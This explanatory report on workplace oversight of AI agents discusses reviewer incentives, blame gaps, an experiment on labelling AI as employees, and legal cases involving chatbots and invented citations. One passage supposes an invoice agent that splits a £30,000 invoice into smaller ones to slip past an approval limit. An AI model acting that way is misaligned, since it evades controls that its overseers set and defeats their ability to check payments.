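Telling the manager that she will have to account for her mistakes costs less than paying bonuses, so a company may prefer it, and it can work. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people made fewer errors of omission and commission in a simulated flight task when they had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance.

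*Automation Bias* (1998), an earlier experiment by the same research group, however, found that telling professional pilots they would be accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of what they had been told, checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful pilots. An employer can't necessarily produce that feeling by telling reviewers they are accountable.

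The kind of accountability also matters. In their 1999 research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that people think more carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to explain how they reached the decision to someone who wants accuracy and whose view they don't know. If they know which answer their audience prefers, they tend to shift towards it. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend what they have already done.

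Managers are likely to check defensively when a company punishes only one kind of mistake. With the earlier costs of £2,000 for a bad payment and £40 for a delay, the manager should hold an invoice if the chance that it is bad exceeds about 2 percent. If the finance director criticises her for bad payments but never for delays, she will hold anything that looks slightly odd. In the extreme case, she holds all 400 drafts to stop 4 bad ones. That saves £8,000 but costs £15,840 in delays, so the company would be better off if she approved everything. It would be fairer to hold her accountable for both kinds of mistake, and to judge her by what she checked as well as by how each payment turned out.

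### The employer's options

Paying for vigilance is reasonable while the AI still makes frequent errors. At an error rate of 10 percent, the reward in the simple model has to be 5 per correct output, and a smaller bonus might be enough for someone who takes pride in the work. At 0.1 percent, accuracy bonuses won't work, and the company would do better to pay for time and for checks it can observe.

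Seeding errors suits work with large volumes, clear right answers and a safe way to remove them afterwards. Checking invoices meets these conditions, but medical diagnoses and dismissals mostly don't. The airport evidence supports seeding for keeping people alert, but it doesn't test the bonus that Yin and colleagues recommend, because airports mainly use feedback and retraining.

As the AI improves, audits of ordinary work give a reviewer little incentive to be careful. If one draft in 1,000 is bad and an auditor checks 50 a week, the sample contains a bad draft only about once every 20 weeks, even if the manager approves every draft without reading it, so a clean audit can't show whether she is careful. The company still needs audits to measure the error rate. They can also motivate her if the auditor examines how she checked a draft, for example by asking which supplier record she compared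 it with.

Companies can pay far less to keep reviewers attentive when they can predict where an AI will make mistakes. Knowledge at Wharton advises them to prefer systems that are reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others, so that people know where to look. Suppose the agent makes four errors in 400 drafts. If the errors could be in any draft, p is 0.01 for every draft, and an effort of 0.5 costs up to 50 × 400 = 20,000 a week in accuracy pay. If they occur only in 20 drafts with new bank details, p is 0.2 for those drafts and zero for the rest, and the same effort costs up to 2.5 × 20 = 50.

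The pattern of a tool's failures seems to affect what people notice. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2025), a newsletter on airport security, describes an experiment in which screeners had 15 seconds per bag and help from an automatic explosives detector. Their success at finding guns and knives depended strongly on how the detector failed. A company would have to test which pattern helps its reviewers, and test again after each update, because a new version may fail on different cases.

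The last option is to drop the reviewer and bear the loss. A proper check that takes three minutes at £30 an hour costs £1.50. If it catches 70 percent of bad payments and each bad payment costs £2,000, the check pays for itself only if more than about one payment in 930 is bad. For £200,000 invoices, the threshold falls to about one in 93,000, so the company might let small payments through unchecked and have the manager review only the large ones. It would have to watch for fraudsters who learn to send small invoices. It should also stop putting her name on the payments she no longer checks.

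## Accountability gaps: who is blamed and who had control

When the real supplier asks where its £18,400 is, the finance director opens the payment record and finds only the name of the manager who approved the invoice, so he asks her to explain. The record doesn't include the project lead who configured the agent or whoever designed the approval screen. Blame at this company has started with someone who had very little control, whereas the fifth premise of the common argument is that blame falls on those who had control.

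Blame can go wrong in several ways. Sometimes nobody seems to deserve it, and sometimes the person nearest the failure gets it. Staff may also come to feel that the software is responsible, although nobody can discipline software. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a company names one person who must always answer for the agent, it will always have someone to ask, but it may punish a person who couldn't have prevented the harm.

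### When nobody seems to deserve the blame

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for a result only if she had control over it, which means that she knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
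3. The maker and the operator are therefore not responsible for the actions they could neither predict nor control.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

So nobody is responsible for those actions. Matthias thought society would have to either live with this gap or give up such machines, and he didn't think giving them up was realistic.

The first premise is widely accepted and resembles the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer. The second needs some updating, because many of today's agents don't learn while they work. The model inside them stays the same until the vendor replaces it. But nobody can predict all their outputs, so Matthias could argue that the machine is unpredictable because it is complicated, rather than because it learns, and keep the rest of his argument.

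The third premise is the weak one. A cook who leaves fish out overnight can't predict which customer will fall ill, but he is still responsible when one does, because he knew the fish could make people ill. Likewise, the project lead couldn't have known that a fake invoice would arrive on a particular Tuesday, but anyone who lets an agent copy account numbers from invoices can foresee that it will eventually copy a false one, because fraudsters have long sent companies fake invoices. The people who chose the agent, configured it and decided how much to check remain answerable for the kinds of error they could foresee.

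This reply doesn't cover behaviour that nobody has seen before. Suppose an agent can't get a £30,000 invoice past an approval limit, so it splits the invoice into four smaller ones, and nobody has heard of an agent doing this. Blaming the project lead would be harsh. But the excuse works only once, because anyone who hears about the incident can foresee the next one. The company can also accept a duty to explain the incident and put it right without admitting that anyone was at fault. Matthias's gap therefore seems real but small, at least for ordinary office work.

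Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), argue that the lack of a blameworthy person, which they call a culpability gap, is only one of four responsibility gaps. They also argue that organisations and laws contribute to these gaps, as well as technology. In a moral accountability gap, the people involved can't explain what they did and why. In a public accountability gap, citizens can't get an explanation from officials. In an active responsibility gap, people don't know what they should be doing to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to do it.

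An active responsibility gap could explain much of what happened at the invoice desk. Before the desk used the agent, clerks typed in the account numbers, and the experienced ones noticed when a number changed. The project lead may then have assumed that the manager would check the numbers, while the manager assumed that the agent did. If so, nobody decided to stop checking. A company can find this kind of gap before any money goes missing by listing what staff used to do and asking who does each task now.

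### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the technology by taking the blame for its failure.

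One of her cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened and then stuck, so the reactor began to lose cooling water. A light on the control panel went out because the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean that the valve had actually closed. Another instrument seemed to show that there was too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor's core melted.

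A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions had turned a malfunction into a serious accident. It also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. Blaming the accident on "operator error" alone leaves out the people who decided what the indicator light would show.

The green tick on the invoice manager's screen has the same flaw as that light. It shows that the agent found an order with the right amount, and she took it to mean the payment was safe. If the finance director's inquiry looks no further than the manager's signature, the company will replace or retrain her and leave the screen unchanged.

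The term is easy to overuse, though, because the person nearest a failure sometimes deserves part of the blame. If the screen had shown that the account number had changed, and the manager had signed the draft while chatting on the phone, she would have had control and failed to use it. The company also gave her too many invoices, which would reduce her share of the blame but not remove it.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) concludes that simply pairing an employee with AI can make her seem mainly responsible, even when she isn't. This may happen because she seems to have been the one free to choose. Blaming her would be especially unfair in work such as lending, where bank staff in the earlier interviews had to explain decisions they couldn't change.

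### The organisation-chart experiment

The manager herself, though, may feel that the agent made the mistake. Some companies encourage this by giving agents names and job titles. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which matches invoices to orders, drafts approvals and gets monthly performance reviews. A human manager still has to approve the payments.

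Wiles and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31 percent said their leaders describe AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 percent said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or workflow chart. When asked whose fault it is if the AI gets something wrong, one manager said "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

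About a week later, 857 of the managers took part in an experiment, and the researchers analysed the results of the 813 who passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors built in. Human-resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget reports. The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied the account of who had drafted them:

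- an AI tool that the manager had used
- ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager
- Alex, a human employee who reported to the manager

Afterwards, the managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, their organisation's leaders and anyone else.

Managers could also ask for another person to review the documents. When asking carried no penalty, nearly all of them did. In a second version, managers who asked gained three reward tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. This gave them a reason to ask only if they thought they had done badly.

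Across the full sample, calling the AI an employee made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. Differences appeared among managers whose organisations already list AI agents on their org charts. The table shows the average for the AI-tool group, and that average plus the estimated effect of the AI-employee label.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: AI employee | AI agents on chart: AI tool | AI agents on chart: AI employee |
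|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 41% | 41% | 37% | 30% |
| Combined accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when it could cost them | 46% | 48% | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | 58% | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | 17% | 19% | 27% |

The combined score, known as F1, falls if a manager misses errors or flags things that aren't wrong. It fell from 0.44 to 0.37, a 16 percent drop that is the most widely quoted result. Requests for another review rose from 50 to 72 percent, a 44 percent increase also quoted in many summaries.

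These figures come from a March 2026 draft that the researchers marked as preliminary. They published a revised version on 1 July. *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* (Dunham, 2026) reports that the revised version shows the same 16 percent drop for managers with AI agents on their charts and barely any change for most others.

The AI employee label had a different effect from the human one. In the March draft, managers in the subgroup who thought a human subordinate had written the documents did no worse than those who thought the documents came from an AI tool. Across the whole sample, managers gave the team about 12 points more of the responsibility with a human subordinate than with an AI tool, but these points came almost entirely from the AI system's share, and managers kept roughly the same share for themselves. In the subgroup, the AI employee label reduced the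 managers' own share by about 9 points.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

If 23 percent of the managers in the experiment also had AI agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or just over 60 for each label. In groups that small, chance matters a lot. The increase in requests for another review is the most solid result. The drop in accuracy meets the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, but the shift in responsibility meets only a looser 10 percent standard.

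The experiment's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels and the main outcomes but keeps the full analysis plan private, so it doesn't show whether the researchers planned to look at this subgroup before they saw the results. Wiles and colleagues checked whether managers' use of AI, industry or company size could explain the pattern, and none of these reproduced it.

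Even if the result is real, it doesn't show that putting an agent on the organisation chart makes managers careless. The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they couldn't assign managers to companies at random. Companies with agents on their charts were larger and more often in technology, and their managers were more junior. Some other feature of these companies could make the label matter.

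Besides the word "employee", the descriptions differed in how long the AI had been in use. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. A manager might reasonably check a new tool more closely than a familiar assistant, but this can't easily explain why the label mattered only at some companies.

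Managers in the subgroup caught only 30 percent of the errors on average when they thought an AI employee had written the documents, so most were right to want help, and the rules rewarded them for asking. In the March draft, the AI employee label also made their decisions about when to ask match their performance more closely. Critics of AI employees have nevertheless described the extra requests for review as passing the buck, a phrase that Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, used in an interview with Fortune.

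A second review could recover some of the lost accuracy. Suppose second reviewers catch errors at the same rate as the first, and independently. With the AI-tool label, half the managers ask for a second review and the company catches about 49 percent of errors overall. With the AI-employee label, 72 percent ask and the company catches about 45 percent. The gap shrinks from 7 points to 4, but the company pays for many more reviews. The gap would shrink less if the second reviewer also assumed that checking is someone else's job.

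Managers who believed they had used an ordinary AI tool still missed 59 percent of the errors, so the label was not the main problem. At the invoice desk, calling the agent "software" instead of "Heath" might make the manager feel more responsible, but she still wouldn't see the account number on her screen.

### What the press left out

Several accounts of the experiment don't mention that the effect appeared only in a subgroup. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026), in Fortune, reports that participants who thought an AI employee had written the document found fewer errors and took less responsibility. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* applies the 16 and 44 percent figures to managers in general.

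The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), whose research institute employs Wiles's co-authors, does something similar. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) and *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) both report 18 percent fewer errors caught and mention only the study of more than 1,200 managers. The 18 percent figure is close to the fall in the March draft's subgroup, which works out at about 19 percent. Across all the managers, the fall was close to zero.

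Krass reports in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the overall differences were insignificant but that the subgroup behaved differently. The distinction matters to a company with no AI agents on its org chart, because its managers resemble the majority, for whom the label changed little.

Rogelberg reports that the group assigned an AI employee had 10 percent less trust in how their company would use AI and 7 percent more concern about being replaced. But in the March draft, the finding about trust comes from the survey, not the experiment. Managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate or employee reported less trust and more worry about their jobs, but also more optimism and more interest in adopting AI.

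In the experiment, the label had no significant effect on managers' worries about their jobs, their excitement about AI or their wish to adopt it. The survey can't show that talk of AI employees lowers trust, because a company that talks this way may also be cutting staff. It does suggest that the idea is unpopular, since only about a third of managers in the AI-tool group said they would be comfortable with an AI agent on their organisation chart.

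### Feeling responsible without a real choice

In the organisation-chart experiment, managers had the same control over the documents whatever the label. *Don't blame me* reports an experiment that varied how much control people had. In it, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten short videos. In each video, the drone got into trouble, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out the actions it judged unsafe, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did.

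Participants with one available action felt less responsible for the final crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. Before that crash, the one-action group had also made better decisions and prevented the most crashes, because the AI had left them only the right action.

Everyone could also reject all the actions, but they did so in only about 2 percent of decisions. Rejecting them couldn't save the drone, and the single-action group felt less responsible than the others even with this option. If the invoice manager's reject button doesn't stop a payment, she too will probably feel less responsible for the outcome.

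When participants felt less responsible themselves, they didn't clearly assign more responsibility to the developer or the AI. Their ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar whatever the number of actions. The findings on the AI are inconsistent, since the paper's summary reports no change but its statistics show a difference between the groups with one and six actions. The participants were untrained people watching a simulation, so real overseers may respond differently.

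People who feel less responsible are sometimes right. The participants who had only one available action did have less control. A manager who feels less responsible because the agent is called ALEX-3 still has as much control as before. Training on ownership might help her, but it would be the wrong response to an overseer who has no real choice.

### Naming an owner

A common remedy is to give every AI system a named owner. Dunham quotes Wiles's advice that "Every agent is owned by a person", who will be responsible if the agent does something wrong. The March draft recommends combining this with minimum standards for reviewing high-stakes work, and with reviews that supplement rather than replace a manager's own checking.

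There is a good case for naming an owner for AI. Catalyst's *Who should own AI?*, which draws on a survey of 2,891 European leaders, warns that responsibility can become diffuse when organisations call something "everyone's responsibility" without deliberate ways of holding people to account. A named owner gives suppliers someone to contact and staff someone to warn, and makes it harder for people to blame the agent.

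But naming someone as accountable may achieve little on its own. People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* argues that companies have already done the easy part by setting up committees and putting an executive's name next to "AI governance". It cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of more than 9,000 business and HR leaders, in which 64 percent called AI and decision-making very important to their success, but only 5 percent thought they were leading on it.

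The invoice company could choose any of three people as the agent's owner:

- The accounts manager uses the agent every day and will notice many of its problems. But she can't change its settings, and her requests to the IT department take six weeks. If the company names her, it has simply written down in advance whom it will blame.
- The project lead can change the settings and understands them. But the lead has moved on to another project and no longer sees the payments, so problems may continue for months.
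- The finance director can order changes, delay payments and give the manager more time. But he also owns eleven other systems and may never look at this one.

The finance director is probably the best choice, if he has to look at the agent's errors regularly and can free up the project lead to fix them. His job as owner is to make sure that someone checks the bank details and has what they need to do it, and that someone acts on any problems found. He doesn't need to check invoices himself.

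An owner becomes a scapegoat when the company expects them to answer for things they couldn't know about or change. The risk is greatest when the company appoints the owner after others have chosen and configured the system, or when its inquiry ends once it identifies the owner. A useful test is whether the owner can refuse the role. The role gives the accounts manager some power if she can say, "I won't own this until the screen shows account numbers," and the company then delays the agent. If refusing would damage her career, she is there only to take the blame.

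Some companies may prefer to hold one person responsible for every failure, whatever the cause. If that person is a powerful executive, this gives them a strong reason to look for problems. It can be fair if the executive knowingly accepted the risk, is paid for it and can shut the system down. It is much harder to justify for someone three levels below the executive.

### Matching responsibility to authority

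Lee and colleagues distinguish authority over a decision from accountability for it. A company can match the two by giving the accountable person more authority or by holding them accountable for less.

Giving the manager more authority isn't always safe. If she could both approve payments and change suppliers' bank details, she could pay herself. Accountants therefore usually divide these powers between different people, a practice called separation of duties. Some control over invoices should stay divided, so the company should divide responsibility the same way.

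| Person | What they controlled | What they should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Where the agent got bank details, and how the company tested it | Trusting the invoice, and not testing the agent with fake ones |
| Whoever designed the approval screen | What the manager could see | Leaving out the account number |
| Accounts manager | Whether to approve a draft, given what was on the screen | Approving drafts with visible problems |
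| Finance director | Staff time, payment targets and whether to use the agent at all | Allowing 45 seconds per draft and rewarding speed |

Under this division, the manager should have to explain what she saw and did, but she doesn't deserve blame for the fraudulent payment. The project lead deserves more of the blame, perhaps shared with the person who designed the screen. The law and the company's contract with the vendor may divide the cost differently.

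Different facts would change the table. If the manager had asked twice for account numbers on the screen and the finance director had refused because of the expense, most of the blame would move to him. If the project lead had also warned the manager in writing to check the numbers elsewhere, and she had had time to do so, much of it would move back to her.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* recommends treating responsibility as shared and using it to diagnose problems as well as to punish. It also recommends training staff in when to question or escalate an AI-supported decision, and giving them a safe way to report near misses. These suggestions are sensible, but shared responsibility can easily become the diffuse responsibility that Catalyst describes. It helps to write down each person's share before anything goes wrong, because nobody yet knows who will benefit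 from a vague answer.

### Keeping a decision log

A company can divide blame fairly only if it knows what happened. Constellation Research's *The CEO's AI Dashboard, Part 5* recommends keeping records of how a decision was made, what data and rules went into it, and where someone should have escalated or overridden it.

An ordinary payment record would have said that the agent matched the invoice to an order and that the manager approved it 40 seconds later. This is accurate, and it makes her look careless. A fuller log would also show:

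- that the account number came from the invoice and differed from the one in the supplier records
- what the manager's screen displayed when she approved the draft
- who had set the agent to use the invoice's number, when, and who had agreed to it
- how many drafts were waiting for her and how much time she had for them
- any earlier warnings about bank details, and who received them

With this log, the finance director can see within minutes that she could not have spotted the change. He can also see that his own staffing decisions limited her time. The company should record what the agent read and did as well as the agent's own account of its reasons, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer.

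A log also weakens the excuse that nobody could have foreseen a failure. If it shows that the agent wrongly replaced a supplier's bank details in March and the company did nothing, the company can't call the same error in June unpredictable. Some companies may see this as a reason to keep fewer records. But finance directors should still want records to help them find the cause of errors, and managers should want them in case they need to defend themselves.

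Logs can do harm if they record only what reviewers do. Software can easily time the manager's clicks, but there may be no record of the meeting where someone decided to leave out the account number. The company therefore has to deliberately record decisions about the system, including who rejected a request for a safer design. It should also give the log to someone who neither built the agent nor approves its payments, such as an internal auditor, and let the manager see the entries about her own work.

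## What the law demands of employers and staff

With a full log, the finance director can work out who controlled the £18,400 payment and divide the blame accordingly. However he divides it, the company still owes the real supplier the money. Courts mostly start from the position of whoever lost out, so they usually hold the employer liable, whatever happened inside the firm.

### Why the employer usually pays

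The company owes some debts in its own name, such as the price of the goods. Under vicarious liability, an employer must also pay for many wrongs that its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself. If the manager carelessly sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier can claim from the company without proving that its directors were careless too.

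AI has so far changed very little about who is legally responsible for work. Nobody can sue an AI system, because it isn't a legal person, and an employer that uses one is generally liable for the results.

In common-law countries, an employee who negligently causes harm can also be personally liable for compensation, and an employer who has paid the victim can in principle recover the money from the employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), Britain's highest court allowed this against a lorry driver who had reversed into his own father. Insurers later agreed not to use the ruling except in cases of collusion or wilful misconduct. A manager who signs a bad payment is therefore much more likely to lose her job than to have to repay the money.

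The main exceptions are people who owe a duty in their own name. A solicitor, for example, owes a duty to the court that she can't pass to her firm. Some American discrimination laws also allow claims against individual supervisors, as an employment lawyer notes in *Take a Human to Work Day*, a podcast from the law firm Mintz. Anyone who lies or steals at work is also personally responsible for it.

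### Air Canada's chatbot and Deloitte's report

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after the trip, and the airline refused to pay.

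In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

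The tribunal's decision on Air Canada's chatbot doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary negligence law and would probably convince many of them. Nobody at the airline had approved the chatbot's answer, and the tribunal didn't need to find an employee at fault to hold the airline liable.

The Australian government paid Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 to review a computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. People at Deloitte were supposed to have checked the report. After it came out in July 2025, Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited academic works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version in October that it had used GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The government department said the recommendations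 hadn't changed.

Deloitte and the department settled their dispute out of court with a partial refund, because some of the work the department had bought was defective. That remedy suits a case where the errors seem to have done little damage. If the department had cut someone's benefits because of an invented ruling, though, a refund to the department would not have compensated that person.

### Lawyers and invented citations

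The leading English decision on lawyers who rely on AI is Sharp (2025), *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*. The case involved a homeless man's claim for housing. His barrister, who was still in training, wrote a document citing five cases that didn't exist. She denied using AI to write it, and the court never established where the cases came from. When the council's solicitor asked for copies of the cases, the man's lawyers replied that these were "cosmetic errors". An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each.

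The law centre had to pay even though all it had done was trust a specialist. Solicitors are responsible for work others do on their behalf, and Sharp applied the same principle to AI. A lawyer who uses AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the government's database of legislation, before relying on them. The same duty applies to a lawyer who relies on a colleague's research. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure their staff comply, and courts can ask whether they have done so.

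A paralegal at the law centre had sent the email about cosmetic errors, so she appeared to be its author. Internal emails later showed that the barrister had drafted it, the paralegal's supervisor had approved it, and she had passed every question to one of them. The court found her not at fault in any way. The fuller record cleared the most junior person involved, as the decision log would clear the invoice manager.

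In a second case heard at the same time, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client did with AI tools. BIICL, a British legal research institute, reports that 18 of the 45 authorities cited in their witness statements did not exist. The solicitor admitted his error and reported himself to his regulator.

Lawyers can go to prison for contempt of court if they put false material before a judge, but only if they know it is false or don't honestly believe it is true. Solicitor News describes a 2026 case in which a solicitor had failed to verify a paralegal's research. The judge declined to start contempt proceedings because the evidence didn't show that the solicitors knew the material was false.

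### Two supervisors and a rule that didn't exist

A year after *Ayinde*, a case about a large law firm tested supervisors' duties. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), a judgment on an insolvency application by Pinsent Masons, reconstructs the error from 59 pages of AI chat records.

On 20 March 2026, the court asked the firm what power it had to release a departing liquidator from liability. A junior associate asked an AI system the firm was piloting. The system invented a rule granting that power, and later produced the rule's supposed text with a warning to check the wording on the government's legislation website. The junior associate emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning AI. The senior associate had once looked for such a power and found none, so she assumed her colleague had found something she had missed.

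On 30 March the junior associate had the AI system draft a reply to the court. The partner in charge approved it about an hour after receiving it and assumed the quotation was accurate. The senior associate then gave the reply only a cursory review because the partner had already checked it. After both had approved it, the junior associate asked the AI system about the quotation again, and it repeatedly recommended checking the source. The reply went out nine minutes after the last warning.

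The judge was surprised by a rule he had never noticed, so he looked it up. When the court asked where the words came from, the firm sent a second letter, also drafted with AI, which described them as a summary of several provisions. Mullen did not believe this. SCC Online's *Verify Before You File* (2026) reports that if the firm had explained the error clearly and apologised, he might have done no more than make sure it bore the costs. Instead, two of its lawyers had to give evidence in court. The firm also reported itself to the solicitors' regulator and paid its clients' costs.

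UK Human Rights Blog's *Another cautionary tale about AI “hallucinations” in legal research* (2026) calls this "an unfortunate case of delegation". The firm had a sensible policy, which required staff to check every AI output for facts and sense and told supervisors to check AI-assisted work "in the usual way". But the usual check of a junior colleague's research evidently didn't include looking up the rule. Juniors who copied rules out of a book seldom invented one, so the risk may have been tolerable then.

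Courts sometimes make the firm pay instead of the individual. Legal Futures' *Judge blames law firm not solicitor for fake AI cases* reports that a judge ordered the firm Gordon & Thompson to pay costs, partly because of its administrative failures. The solicitor had blamed time pressure, which the judge said was "never an excuse" for filing misleading documents. A court can reasonably say this to a law firm, but it would be much less reasonable for the firm to say it to the solicitor if the firm had set his workload.

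### The vendor's share

Employers want the company that sold them the AI to pay. In *Mobley v Workday*, the best-known American case on the subject, Derek Mobley sued in 2023, alleging that Workday's software for screening job applicants had led employers to reject him because of his race, age and disability. In 2025 the judge provisionally allowed the age claim to go ahead on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

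The case was still pending in 2026, according to Mintz. Workday had argued that it could be liable only if the employers using its software were liable too. The court rejected this and let claims under California law proceed based on Workday's own work for those employers. Nobody has yet proved that the software discriminates. Even if Workday loses, its customers will remain responsible for their hiring decisions.

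The invoice company's position is weaker than Mobley's. Its claim would depend mainly on its contract with the vendor, and software contracts often cap what the vendor has to pay. New European rules on defective products, which cover software and apply from December 2026, won't help because they compensate individuals for injuries and damage to private property, not companies for lost money.

### Europe's duties to oversee

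Liability applies after something has gone wrong, but the European Union's AI Act also sets rules for how companies oversee some systems in advance. These rules cover "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, promotion, dismissal, monitoring staff and judging whether a person can repay a loan. An agent that matches invoices is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

Article 14 applies to the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design it so that the people overseeing it can:

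- understand what it can and can't do, and spot when it is malfunctioning
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer, such as an employer that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

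The two articles cover most of what Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer, but neither explicitly requires enough time for review. An employer could give a trained, authorised reviewer 45 seconds for each job applicant and claim to comply, although a court might well decide that "support" includes enough time to do the work. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias may also achieve little, since the doctors in the experiment by Qazi and colleagues had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when given flawed advice.

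These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The National Law Review reported that the package took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, apply from 2 August 2028.

Article 4, on AI literacy, covers AI systems in general, so it can apply to AI used for processing invoices. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. In the Omnibus, the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage AI literacy. Guides written in 2025 describe the older version, so employers should read the amended article itself. The requirement to use trained overseers for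 high-risk systems is separate.

### When human involvement counts

European data-protection law already restricts decisions made without real human involvement. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person consents. An employer can also avoid the rule by involving a human in the decision, which gives it a strong incentive to claim that it did.

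Uber closed several drivers' accounts after its software pointed to fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what qualifications the reviewers had, and it had not given the drivers a chance to tell their side. In a related case, the court ordered the taxi company Ola to explain the fraud scores it gave its drivers.

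European regulators said in earlier guidance that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all relevant information. Under the Amsterdam court's approach, the employer must produce evidence that its reviewers meet these standards, and a name in a "reviewed by" box won't be enough.

In December 2023, the EU's highest court ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. This can be so even if a loan officer signs off on the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Also in 2025, the Dutch data-protection authority consulted on guidance that treats time pressure and unclear screens as threats to meaningful review.

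### California's law on dismissals

California enacted a law specifically on firing and disciplining staff on 30 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that the bill would be the first such law in the United States. The governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, which would also have required notices to job applicants, according to the employment law firm Fisher Phillips.

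The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), works like this:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. The definition covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement.
2. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses.
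3. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. The employee can then ask for a description of the data about them that the system used.

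The third step gives the reviewer real power, because her conclusion blocks the employer from using the output. The second step is weaker. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer for slow work, but a faulty scanner has missed a third of her parcels. A reviewer who checks the recommendation against the scanner data will find that they match. The law allows the reviewer to interview the packer's colleagues but doesn't require it.

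The law doesn't define "primarily" either. An employer could say that a supervisor made the decision and only glanced at the score, in which case it would owe the packer no notice. The burden of proof should discourage this, because once someone shows that the employer used a system in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules.

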